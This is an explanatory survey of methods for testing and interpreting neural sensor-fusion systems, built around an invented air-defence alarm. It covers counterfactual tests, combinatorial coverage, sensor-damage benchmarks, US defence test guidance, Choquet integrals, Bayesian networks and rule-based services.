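In *Explainable AI and Counterfactuals for Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Engineered Systems* (2023), Raz, Miller and colleagues proposed a practice called counterfactual test and evaluation. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Testers invent scenarios that training doesn't normally include, run the system in them, and compare the result with what they expected. The aim is to find hidden faults and the limits within which the system is safe to use. Raz and colleagues suggest that conventional tests may never activate some regions of a network's hidden layers.

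One such test starts from the credits that a method like SHAP assigns. Raz points out that credits identify the most significant inputs but don't show what happens when those inputs are absent. The tester therefore removes the input with the most credit, or leaves the input with the least credit as the only one, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. In the invented air-defence alarm, the radar has the most credit and the camera the least. The alarm sounds above 0.5:

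| Test | Sensors left | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | All three | 0.90 | Yes |
| Remove the radar | Camera and receiver | 0.20 | No |
| Leave only the camera | Camera | 0.20 | No |
| Remove the receiver | Radar and camera | 0.40 | No |
| Remove the camera | Radar and receiver | 0.70 | Yes |

The results for the radar and the camera fit their credits, but the receiver's modest credit of 0.23 doesn't show that the alarm depends on it completely. Raz describes counterfactual testing as a search for necessary causes, the conditions without which the outcome would not have occurred. For this alarm the radar and the receiver are both necessary. Together they are also sufficient, but neither is sufficient alone, since the radar scores 0.30 by itself and the receiver 0.10. The tester learns this without deciding how to divide the 0.50 that belongs to no single sensor.

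If an alarm still goes off after a sensor is removed, the result is harder to interpret, because overlapping sensors can make up for the missing one. Testers can therefore also remove sensors in pairs.

Testers also need to be clear about which what-if scenario they are testing. Removing the receiver's data shows what the network would do if the receiver broke. To test what the network would do if the aircraft had identified itself, they need to supply the signal a working receiver would have passed on. Testers worried about alarms for airliners need this second test.

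According to Raz, conventional systems engineering guidance discourages test cases that contradict a system's requirements, whereas counterfactual testing calls for them. For example, if the receiver is required to be always on, a counterfactual tester will switch it off.

### Searching for the nearest case with a different output

Instead of choosing a change by hand, a tester can have a program search for one. Raz adopts a method that Dandl and colleagues published in 2020. For an actual case $x$, it looks for an altered case $x'$ that makes four quantities as small as possible:

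$$\bigl(\,o_1(f(x'), y'),\;\; o_2(x, x'),\;\; o_3(x, x'),\;\; o_4(x', X)\,\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y'$ is the output the tester wants to reach, and $X$ is the recorded data. Each quantity stands for an aim:

- **Reach the other output.** $o_1$ is the gap between the network's new output and the wanted one.
- **Stay close to the case.** $o_2$ measures how far the inputs have moved in total.
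- **Change few inputs.** $o_3$ counts the inputs that have changed.
- **Remain plausible.** $o_4$ measures how unlike the recorded data the altered case is.

Suppose the aircraft behind the alarm is a jet flying straight at the post at 250 metres a second, without an identification signal. The tester wants to know what would bring the score below 0.5. These candidates and scores are invented:

| Change | New score | Inputs changed | Plausible? |
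|---|---|---|---|
| The jet sends an identification signal | 0.15 | 1 | Yes |
| It turns 40 degrees away from the post | 0.45 | 1 | Yes |
| It slows to 200 m/s and turns 15 degrees away | 0.48 | 2 | Yes |
| It slows to 20 m/s | 0.30 | 1 | No, it would fall out of the sky |

The method scores the four quantities separately instead of adding them up. A candidate drops out only if another is at least as good on all four and better on at least one, so the search usually returns several answers. Raz lists this as a drawback because some people find it disconcerting to get more than one explanation, but the variety is useful to a tester. The turn of 40 degrees, for example, shows that an attacker could turn away until the alarm stopped and then turn back.

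Like Kernel SHAP, the search works without access to the weights. In 2023 Raz noted that the existing examples were mostly one-off decisions, such as mortgage applications, and that the method's value for real-time systems with noisy inputs had yet to be explored. *SAFE-RL* (2024) went somewhat in that direction, generating counterfactuals for networks that drive a car or play Atari games. It identifies the areas of the image that most influence the network's action, then uses a second network to alter mainly those areas. It grades the results on three of the same aims: whether the action changes, how close the new image is to the old one, and how little of the image is altered.

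### What would have happened under another decision

Testers can rerun a network on altered data as often as they like. But if a system chose an action that turned out badly, they need a model of the world as well as the network to find out whether another action would have gone better, because they can't repeat the real events.

Raz and colleagues describe a method for this in space surveillance, where a network trained by reinforcement learning allocates sensors to objects in orbit. They begin with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability given its causes. This one estimates the expected reward of an action from the state of the environment and the trained network's allocation. A "twin network" then sets two copies of the world side by side. The factual copy represents what happened and the counterfactual copy represents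 what might have happened. They share background conditions that the action doesn't affect. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use what happened in the factual world to update the probabilities of the shared conditions.
2. In the counterfactual world, set the action to the alternative and delete every arrow leading into it. Judea Pearl, who developed this kind of causal analysis, calls the operation "do".
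3. Compute the outcome in the counterfactual world from the updated conditions and the new action.

Deleting the arrows matters because the trained network's choice of action depends on the situation. If it usually picks action 2 when a target is quiet, then observing action 2 suggests that the target is quiet. Setting the action by force removes this misleading clue.

Raz and colleagues describe a case in which the system took action 1 and the risk turned out to be high, and ask whether the risk could have been lower under a different action. They give no probabilities, so the ones used here are invented. The actual and what-if cases share only one condition, whether the target is active, and the prior probability that it is active is 0.3.

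| | Target active | Target quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of high risk under action 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of high risk under action 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

High risk under action 1 is much more likely with an active target, so seeing it raises the probability that the target was active:

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{high risk}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66$$

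The chance that the risk would also have been high under action 2 is then

$$0.66 \times 0.4 + 0.34 \times 0.1 \approx 0.30$$

Without the evidence from the factual world, the answer would have been $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. The higher figure is fairer for judging this decision because it reflects that the target was probably active. Action 2 would still have been the safer choice.

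The figure of 0.30 assumes that the two worlds have only activity in common. They may share other factors, such as a passing cloud that would have spoiled the observation under either action. If every situation that is high-risk under action 2 is also high-risk under action 1, the answer becomes $0.19/0.41 \approx 0.46$. If the two kinds of situation overlap as little as the probabilities in the table allow, it is about 0.22. Records of past allocations can't show which value is right, because nobody can take both actions at the same moment. An accurate simulator can, by replaying the same scene with the same random events and a different action.

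### Choosing which conditions to test

Testers of conventional software can roughly measure how thorough their tests are by how much of the program's code the tests run. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that the methods for very reliable software, such as flight software, depend on such measures, which don't apply to neural networks. A fusion network does nearly the same multiplications for every aircraft, so a single test would run almost all of its code. NIST's alternative is to count the combinations of input conditions that the tests include.

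Suppose the testers at the air-defence post list five conditions: weather, time of day, type of aircraft, height of approach and state of the receiver. Each has four levels, such as clear, rain, fog and snow. Testing every full combination would take $4^5 = 1{,}024$ flights, or well over a year at two a day. If the testers settle for covering every pair of levels, such as fog with a jammed receiver, the number to cover is

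$$\binom{5}{2} \times 4^2 = 10 \times 16 = 160$$

Each flight has one level of every condition, so it covers ten pairs. Sixteen well-chosen flights cover all 160 pairs in eight days. A set of tests that covers every pair is called a covering array.

The saving in flights is large, but it depends on one or two conditions being enough to cause a failure. If the network fails only when fog, night and a jammed receiver occur together, the 16 flights may well miss the failure. They can cover at most 160 of the 640 combinations of three levels, and covering them all takes at least 64 flights.

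The same count can describe a collection of data. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of possible combinations that appear in the collection. Its example has four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and three features with two possible values each: hair or no hair, live birth or no live birth, and ocean or woods. The four animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs, or 83%. One missing pair is hair without live birth, so a network trained on this collection would have no example of an animal like the platypus.

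Differences in coverage can help predict whether a network will work somewhere new. Lanus and Freeman describe a network that learned to recognise aircraft in images from Southern California and did worse on images from Northern California. A network trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the pairs in the southern images than the southern images covered of the pairs in the northern ones. This result supports the idea but doesn't establish it, because it comes from only two regions. In a related experiment, adding a few images chosen to fill gaps in coverage improved accuracy more than adding the same number of randomly chosen images.

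Testers also have to decide which conditions belong on the list. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes an experiment on this. The researchers trained 31 small networks to find aircraft in satellite images, each time leaving out one level of one condition. Leaving out a level of image resolution, landscape or hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the camera's angle affected neither. A random label, included as a control, had no significant effect. The method needs many more networks when conditions interact. For five conditions with four levels each, it would take 20 networks to leave out each level once, and 160 to leave out each pair of levels from different conditions.

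### Tests with missing and damaged sensor data

For driving networks, researchers have run what-if tests on a large scale. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, report results for detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR. Some tests take data away entirely. These are mAP scores on nuScenes:

| Detector | All data | LiDAR removed | LiDAR with a narrow field of view | LiDAR cut to four beams | All cameras removed |
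|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 22.4 | 47.7 | 60.4 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 49.8 | 59.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.4 | 48.2 | 54.8 | 63.2 |

Without LiDAR, the scores of UniTR, SparseFusion, TransFusion and BEVFusion all fall to about zero. MoME, which Park, Kim and colleagues proposed for coping with sensor failures, sends each possible object to a camera, LiDAR or joint branch, and keeps more than half of its score in the same condition.

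Other tests leave both sensors running but damage their data. One benchmark applies 20 kinds of simulated damage at five levels of severity to scenes from KITTI, another driving dataset. The scores below are average precision for cars, averaged over the five levels:

| Condition | Focals Conv-F | MVX-Net |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 85.9 | 78.6 |
| Strong sunlight | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 63.0 |
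| Rain | 42.0 | 43.9 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 27.3 |
| Average of all 20 kinds of damage | 73.7 | 67.5 |

Focals Conv-F is better than MVX-Net in undamaged scenes and on average, but MVX-Net is far better in fog. A buyer in a foggy port might reasonably choose MVX-Net despite its lower average. Such steep falls in score are also avoidable, since RoboFusion-L, a separately trained system, scored 88.0 without damage and 85.3 in snow.

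A network that performs well when a sensor is missing may perform badly when a sensor gives misleading data. When Thai and colleagues tested MoME with simulated LiDAR crosstalk, which is interference between LiDAR units, its score on nuScenes fell from 71.2 to 10.8, much lower than its score with no LiDAR at all. BEVFusion's published score under crosstalk is 67.3, though its tests used a different mix of severities. Testers therefore have to examine missing and misleading sensors separately.

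These scores measure how well a detector finds objects, and a 50-point fall doesn't translate directly into a number of collisions or missed attacks. The US think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

### What US defence guidance requires

US defence policy now requires part of this approach. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, explains that manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks describe how to do it.

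The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect in December 2024 and covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works in realistic use. Its most important provision for the green-bus problem concerns an independent test set, which may not share any examples with the development data and which testers must withhold from the developers. The set has to represent real operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and contain examples unlike those in training. The manual lists combinatorial testing among the methods testers can use. One of its suggested measures of adequacy is whether the data contain the feature interactions that occur in the real environment.

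The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as the air-defence network does. It leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover the sensor-allocation network in the space example or the language models that advocates hope to use for high-level fusion.

In February 2025, the Department of Defense published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. It covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system. The department published a companion guidebook on autonomous systems that September.

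The February guidebook advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, because the two may need different methods. Covering arrays and standard statistical designs may not find the worst cases. The statistical designs assume that a system's behavior changes smoothly between the tested points. If the threat score is 0.90 for an aircraft at 10 km and 0.88 at 12 km, a tester would normally assume a similar score at 11 km. A neural network's score could drop to 0.20 there, and no physical theory would have predicted it. The guidebook therefore recommends adversarial search, in which a program uses each test result to choose a next test that is more likely to make the system fail. The available tools for this need a simulator that the authorities have approved for the purpose.

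### Conditions that nobody listed

A covering array includes only the conditions that testers list. For Brown's network, testers would list vehicle colour only if somebody had already suspected that it mattered, and that person could have added green buses to the training data instead. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that the conditions affecting an AI system may not be known in advance. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concludes that no single dataset can represent every possible scenario. In air defence, an enemy will also look for conditions that the testers left out.

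Adversarial search helps a little, because it can find failures at points that no tester would have picked. But it searches only the variables that the simulator contains, so if the simulator has no green buses, the search will never test one.

The better reply is to plan for scenarios that are not on the list. In runtime assurance, a simpler and more dependable model runs alongside the neural network, and a monitor continually selects which of them to use. The monitor can check whether the current data lie outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the output sharply. At the air-defence post, the fallback might be a fixed rule based on speed, heading and identification. This design gives testers more work, as the Department of Defense admits in its February guidebook. They have to show that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch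 works and that the fallback is good enough. The monitor can also miss problems, because a simple range check will not detect a new combination of inputs that are each ordinary on their own.

### Inputs that could not occur

A failed test proves little if its inputs could never occur in practice. For example, if a tester adds fog to the camera image but leaves the LiDAR data unchanged, the combined inputs don't match any real weather. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that engineers have adapted several conventional test methods to neural networks, but that generating valid and meaningful inputs is still difficult.

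Aiming for plausible cases is supposed to prevent this, but it favours altered cases that resemble the recorded data, whereas counterfactual testing is meant to try situations that the data lack. A green school bus is implausible by the standard of Brown's image collection, so a search that followed this aim closely would avoid the case that exposes the fault.

Testers can resolve the conflict by judging plausibility from physics and common sense instead of from the dataset. A jet cannot fly at 20 metres a second, but a bus can be green even if the dataset contains no green buses. Testers can also create the condition in real trials. The crew at the air-defence post could unplug the receiver, cover the camera, or ask a friendly pilot to approach with the identification signal switched off. Real trials are slow and expensive, so they are best used to check a sample of the simulated results.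 If the network's scores in 20 real approaches closely match its scores in simulations of the same approaches, testers have better grounds for relying on the other thousand simulations.

### Networks that change after the test

The National Academies point out that retraining produces a new version of a model, which engineers must evaluate again. A fusion network may need retraining whenever a sensor, an opponent's tactics or the season changes. Retraining can change all its weights, so a network that passed a test in fog may fail the same test afterward.

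Thai and colleagues' results show that even a careful change can have side effects. They left their detectors' original weights unchanged and added small modules that correct damaged data before the fusion step. Focals Conv-F's score in snow rose from 34.6 to 54.7. On nuScenes, the same kind of repair raised MoME's average score on damaged data by one point, but scores improved in only 11 of the 21 conditions, and the score on undamaged data fell by half a point.

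Testers reply that they can save their scenarios and rerun them on every new version. Several thousand simulated approaches might take a night. The Department of Defense requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain a model and what tests must follow, and it wants testing to continue after the system enters service. Automation doesn't remove the cost of real flights, though. A test also becomes less informative with repeated use. If the developers learn that the network failed with a green bus and add green buses to the training data, the old test no longer shows how the network handles surprises. The manual recommends withholding the independent test set from developers and continuing to enlarge it.

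### Situations with no agreed right answer

All of these tests are easiest to grade when somebody knows the correct output, but threats often have no agreed label. If officers disagree about an aircraft, the tester can't mark a threat score of 0.60 as right or wrong, and more data won't settle the disagreement if it comes from their priorities. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, observe that decision makers in harsh military conditions could reach very different outcomes from the same information, depending on their preferences and priorities.

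Testers can still check whether the output responds as it should when they change the input, which is called metamorphic testing. If the whole scene rotates by 90 degrees around the post and the terrain is the same on every side, the threat score should stay the same. If an aircraft sends a valid identification signal and nothing else changes, the score shouldn't rise. Officers who disagree about how threatening the aircraft is might accept both rules. Differential testing compares two separately built networks and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. It misses mistakes that both networks have learned, for example from training on the same recordings.

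A panel of officers can also sort the scenarios in advance by whether they agree on the need for an alarm. The network must sound an alarm in every scenario where all the officers would want one. If the officers disagree, the testers record the score without grading it. This leaves the hardest cases ungraded, but the agreed cases are essential because a network that gave every aircraft a score of 0.60 would pass both of the metamorphic tests above and sound the alarm for every airliner.

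## The case for fusion that is readable by design

Officers who disagree about whether an alarm was right may still agree on how a system should weigh a fast approach against a valid identification signal. To check that the system weighs them that way, they need to be able to read the step that combines the sensor data. Advocates of readable fusion want engineers to build that step so that a person can inspect it before the system enters service, even if neural networks process each sensor's data.

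In work for NATO in 2018, the data fusion researcher Chee-Yee Chong argued for joining learned perception to model-based reasoning. Perception here means turning echoes or pixels into statements such as "one jet, 12 km out". Model-based reasoning means drawing conclusions from such statements with rules or probabilities that people have written down. Learning suits perception because labelled pictures of jets are plentiful, while nobody can write a formula for how a jet looks in every light. Labelled examples of attacks are rare, so it makes sense to reason about them with a model built from what officers know about how attackers behave. Chong later co-wrote *Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence for Sensor Data Fusion*, which describes opportunities in merging the two fields and calls for more research on explaining the results.

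### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, combines the sensors' confidences using a table with one number for every group of sensors. That number is the group's worth, written $g$. The empty group has a worth of 0, the full group usually has a worth of 1, and adding a sensor to a group can never lower its worth. An invented table for the air-defence post could look like this:

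| Group | Worth |
|---|---|
| Radar | 0.4 |
| Camera | 0.2 |
| Receiver | 0.1 |
| Radar and receiver | 0.8 |
| Radar and camera | 0.5 |
| Camera and receiver | 0.3 |
| All three | 1.0 |

A group's worth is the output the system would give if every sensor in the group were fully confident of a threat and the others had a confidence of zero. In the table, the radar and the receiver have a joint worth of 0.8, above the 0.5 that their separate worths add up to, so they reinforce each other. The radar and the camera have a joint worth of 0.5, below their sum of 0.6, so they partly overlap.

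For a particular aircraft, the program sorts the confidences from highest to lowest. It multiplies each one by the worth that its sensor adds to the group of more confident sensors:

$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{(j)}\,\bigl[g(A_j) - g(A_{j-1})\bigr]$$

Here $h_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest confidence, $A_j$ is the group of the $j$ most confident sensors, and $A_0$ is the empty group. Suppose the radar's confidence is 0.9, the receiver's 0.6 and the camera's 0.3. The result is

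$$C = 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times (0.8 - 0.4) + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.66$$

This is above 0.5, so the alarm sounds. An officer can check the sum on paper. Swapping the radar's and receiver's confidences gives 0.57 from the same table, because the receiver counts for much less without the radar.

Several familiar rules are special cases. If every group has a worth of 1, the result is the highest confidence. If every group except the full one has a worth of 0, the result is the lowest. Worths of 1/3 for single sensors and 2/3 for pairs give the plain average.

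The result always lies between the lowest and highest confidences, which is a serious limit when all the evidence is weak. For the drone at dusk, with scores of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.30, the result could not exceed 0.45 under any table of worths that gives the full group a worth of 1. Bayes' rule gave 0.95 for the same scores, assuming they were accurate and independent.

### Learning the worths from data

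An expert can fill in a small table by hand, but a program can also learn it. In 2019, Islam and colleagues proved that a neural network can compute the Choquet integral, and built one in which each worth has a known place. The network calculates a group's worth as the highest worth of any smaller group inside it plus an increment, and a ReLU stops the increment from going below zero. Training therefore cannot produce a table in which adding a sensor lowers a group's worth. In tests on 300 synthetic examples with three inputs, the network recovered the true worths closely, even when the researchers added noise to the answers.

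They then used it to fuse seven neural networks that classify aerial photographs. On a collection with 30 classes, the fused system was right 97.41% of the time, compared with 96.50% for the best single network. On a second collection with 45 classes, the figures were 97.34% and 96.11%. All seven networks received the same photograph as input, so this tested combining classifiers, not sensors.

Islam and colleagues calculated each network's Shapley value from the table. The calculation needs no baseline because the table already lists the worth of every group of networks. The values ranged from 0.141 to 0.147. An equal share for seven networks is 0.143, so the system had learned something very close to a plain average.

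Islam and colleagues also found a fault in the training data. Most of the time, every network gave one class a confidence of 100% and the rest zero. Because of these ties, the program sorted the networks in their default order, one of 5,040 possible orders for seven networks. Training therefore provided little evidence about most groups of networks. In an earlier experiment with three networks, the shares were less even, and separate tables for each class differed sharply. One network had a share of 0.69 for bridges, and another had 0.64 for mountains. Islam and colleagues caution that an expert still has to interpret such numbers.

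### How the table grows

The table doubles in length with each added sensor, as the number of sets does for Shapley values. Ten sources need 1,024 entries, and Islam and colleagues count 5,120 constraints to keep them consistent. Few people could make sense of a table that long, and few datasets would contain enough examples to fill it in. A post with three or four sensors needs only 8 or 16 entries, so the problem arises mainly when designers treat many separate channels or moments as sources.

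One remedy is to allow interactions only between pairs of sensors. Ten sensors then require 55 numbers, one for each sensor and one for each of the 45 pairs, but the table can't represent an effect that depends on three sensors at once. Another remedy is to combine sensors in stages. Splitting the ten sensors into two groups of five and then combining the two results requires 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 numbers. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes earlier networks that limited interactions to pairs within a hierarchy fixed in advance.

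Designers also commonly set only the single-sensor worths and calculate the others from them. Huang and Wagner (2026), in *Characterisation of Density-based FM generation methods in the context of Information Fusion*, show that single worths don't contain enough information for this. In their synthetic example, three distance sensors have worths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The common shortcuts give very different worths for the pairs:

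| Pair | True worth | Range that the single worths allow | Larger of the two | Sum, capped at 1 | Sugeno's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.87 |

Sugeno's rule adds the two worths and $\lambda$ times their product, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the full group has a worth of 1. It comes close here, but it uses the same $\lambda$ for every pair, so either all pairs reinforce each other or all overlap. It therefore cannot produce the air-defence table, in which the radar reinforces the receiver but overlaps with the camera.

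Data can narrow the ranges. Huang and Wagner generated 50,000 random tables, tested each on 1,000 sets of readings, and kept the best 50. Across those 50, the worths for the first pair ranged only from 0.676 to 0.724. But they produced the correct answers from the true table without noise, so real data would probably leave wider ranges.

### Evidence against a target

Ordinary worths are never negative, which makes it hard to use a sensor whose signal is evidence against a target. Vakharia and Du (2024), in *Bi-capacity Choquet Integral for Sensor Fusion with Label Uncertainty*, give the example of a shadow detector in a system that looks for pedestrians. A strong shadow signal suggests that the spot is not a person, but with ordinary worths the best option is to give the detector a worth of zero, which means ignoring it. Their method instead assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pairing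 of a group of inputs in favour with a group against. The table then grows even faster as inputs are added, since three inputs have 27 pairings and ten have 59,049.

They tested it by detecting pedestrians in low light, using two inputs derived from an ordinary camera and one from a thermal camera. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen pedestrian pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen background pixel.

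| Method | AUC | Typical error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera alone | 0.812 | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbours (compares each pixel with labelled ones) | 0.795 | 0.405 |
| Choquet integral with evidence against | 0.711 | 0.388 |
| Ordinary Choquet integral, best of three | 0.650 | 0.810 |

The extended integral removed much of the false background signal, but it ranked pixels less well than the thermal camera alone. The extended integral was trained on rough boxes around pedestrians, while nearest neighbours needed a label for every pixel, so a comparison between the two favours nearest neighbours.

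An engineer could see from the ordinary tables why they performed poorly. In all three, nearly every worth except the full group's was at or close to zero, so the output was roughly the lowest of the three inputs. This rule was unsuitable because the ordinary camera's inputs are low for pedestrians in the dark.

### Bayesian networks for situations

A worth of 0.8 for the radar and receiver together shows that the combination matters, but not why. A Bayesian network, the kind of cause-and-effect diagram in the space-surveillance example, can show why if its variables represent facts about the situation.

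In an invented network for the air-defence post, one approach in ten is an attack. Attackers approach fast 80% of the time and other aircraft 20% of the time. An aircraft may fail to identify itself because its pilot is hiding or because its transponder is broken, which is true of one aircraft in twenty. These are the probabilities that an aircraft sends no identification signal:

| | Transponder works | Transponder broken |
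|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.90 | 1 |
| No attack | 0.05 | 1 |

The program updates the probability of an attack as the evidence comes in:

| Evidence so far | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| The aircraft approaches fast | 0.31 |
| It sends no identification signal | 0.80 |
| An airfield reports that its transponder is broken | 0.31 |

The fast approach multiplies the odds of an attack by 4, because it is four times as likely from an attacker as from anyone else. Before the airfield's report, the probability of silence is $0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.905$ for an attacker and $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0975$ for anyone else, so silence multiplies the odds by about 9.3. After the report, silence is certain either way, so it multiplies the odds by 1, while the radar evidence still counts in full.

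An officer can follow each step and object to a particular number. For example, if one in five transponders is actually broken, the 0.80 becomes 0.63. It is also clear where the airfield's report fits in the model, whereas a neural network trained only on data from three sensors has no input for it.

Larger networks are harder to read because evidence can travel along many arrows. *Dynamic Explanation of Bayesian Networks with Abductive Bayes Factor Qualitative Propagation* (Matsumoto, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, implemented in Java, for explaining how a network's conclusions change with new evidence. It builds on a method by Marek Druzdzel that follows the direction of each effect, up or down, from one variable to the next, and it adds the strength of each arrow. One measure of strength uses Bayes factors, the numbers that multiply the odds, like the 4 and 9.3 in the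 example. The method calculates these for the most probable explanation, the set of causes that best accounts for the evidence. The other measure is mutual information, the average amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

According to Raz and colleagues, who included this work in a 2022 presentation, the program first finds the most probable states given the evidence. It then follows the positive and negative effects to the variable of interest and displays their strength, along with the remaining uncertainty.

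An ordinary Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, but the number of aircraft in the sky changes. Raz and colleagues address this with multi-entity Bayesian networks, which store reusable fragments and assemble them to fit each situation. A fragment might describe how one aircraft behaves when it escorts another. With five aircraft, the program would make 20 copies, one for each choice of escort and escorted aircraft. Raz and colleagues applied the approach in a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on combining military systems at short notice.

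The main weakness is that somebody has to supply the causes and the probabilities. If the designers forget that transponders can break, the network will keep giving a high probability of attack whatever the airfield reports. Anyone who knows about transponders can at least see the omission in the diagram.

### Separate services and written rules

A system can also keep each job in a separate program, called a service, and combine the outputs with explicit rules. British and American researchers developed this design in the late 2010s for military coalitions, whose members own different sensors and programs and may not want to share all of them. They tested it with London's public traffic cameras.

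Harborne, Willis and colleagues, in *Integrating Learning and Reasoning Services for Explainable Information Fusion*, built two ways to judge whether a road is congested. One is a neural network that takes a still image and outputs a probability. The other, which they call the reasoner, works in steps:

1. A motion-detection program finds moving blobs in a short video.
2. A neural network identifies the cars in every thirtieth frame.
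3. The system matches blobs to cars and measures how fast each car moves across the image.
4. A written rule compares the average speed with the road's speed limit, which comes from a public map.

The rule calculates a flow value from the average speed $\bar v$ and the speed limit $s$, and counts the road as congested if the value is 0.4 or less:

$$f = \tanh\bigl(\bar v \times \tanh(0.08\,s)\bigr)$$

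The function tanh maps positive numbers to values between 0 and 1. Harborne and colleagues describe $f$ as a ratio of the cars' speed to the limit, so for a given speed, a higher limit should lower $f$. But in the printed formula, a higher limit raises it. At an average speed of 0.45, $f$ is 0.39 (congested) for a limit of 20 and 0.42 (not congested) for a limit of 30. The mistake may be in the formula or in the description. A reader can find it with a calculator, but nobody could find a similar mistake by reading the neural network's weights.

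The two methods differed in accuracy and in the explanations they could offer:

| | Neural network | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Still images | 733 short videos |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Explanations | Influential areas of the image, cars found in those areas, similar training images | The speeds and limit it used, the rule it applied |

The reasoner's figures are slightly lower when calculated from its published counts, at 0.76 and 0.85. The gap is large either way, but the conditions weren't equal. The network's training and test images came from the same five locations on the same day, so the test doesn't show how it would perform on an unfamiliar road. The reasoner was also deliberately simple, and its constants came from observing traffic at a range of locations.

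Harborne and colleagues propose using the network as the main detector and the reasoner as a second opinion. If the two agree, the system can report that a road appears congested and that traffic is slow. If they disagree, it can report both findings and ask a person to look. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. Even when the two agree, the reasoner's explanation may not apply to the network, which may have reached the same answer from something else in the image, such as the time of day.

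A companion paper, *Reasoning and Learning Services for Coalition Situational Understanding*, by Harborne, Raghavendra and colleagues, found a much smaller gap when predicting future traffic speeds. A regression tree, which reaches its answer through a series of readable yes-or-no questions, was 89% accurate, and a neural network for sequences did only slightly better. The paper also describes practical advantages of separate services. A written rule can switch to a model trained for bad weather, which cut errors by 33% in those conditions. If one partner withdraws a service, the others can continue. A partner that cannot share an image can still send a text list of the cars found in it.

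In later work from the same research community, users write the rules themselves. *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) describes a graphical tool for defining complex events from simple ones. For example, a user can define a bomb attack as an explosion and a siren within certain limits of time and place, and the tool turns this into a logic program. User tests were still being planned.

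### A map of where each sensor works

Cao and colleagues offered a way to make part of a neural fusion system readable without replacing it. Their comparison of a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector covered about 400,000 objects from three driving datasets in all. The results for nuScenes depend strongly on distance:

| Distance | Both found it | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
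| Under 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

The share of objects that only the camera found was highest between 10 and 30 metres. Cao and colleagues explain that LiDAR points are already sparse at that distance, while the image is still sharp enough to show small objects. Designers often assume instead that LiDAR is the better sensor at short range and that cameras help further out. Of the five listed classes, only traffic cones had more objects found by the camera alone than by LiDAR alone. LiDAR still had the advantage for pedestrians and bicycles.

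The gap in LiDAR's favour also depended on direction. It was about 7 percentage points in front of the car and 20 behind it, probably because the rear camera's wider lens makes objects smaller in the image. The exact shares change with the choice of detectors, but some patterns remained. Camera-only detections were more common for pedestrians than for cars with each of three camera detectors, and in all three datasets.

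Cao and colleagues summarised some of these patterns as rules. Within 30 metres, for instance, both detectors found 89% of cars that had at least 50 LiDAR points. For cones and pedestrians with fewer than five points, the rule is to rely on the camera, but it is right only 54% to 67% of the time.

They also turned the results into a map that gives each small area around the car a reliability for the camera, $S_C$, and one for LiDAR, $S_L$. Each value estimates the share of real objects that the detector would find there, based on distance, direction and the density of LiDAR points. An engineer can look up any area before the car is on the road and check the numbers against new data.

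To use the map, they added a small layer to four existing fusion networks, just before the sensors' features merge. For each area, the layer calculates a score for each sensor $m$ from its features $F_m$ and its reliability $S_m$, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$s_m = w_m \cdot F_m + \lambda \log S_m, \qquad \alpha_m = \frac{e^{s_m}}{e^{s_C} + e^{s_L}}$$

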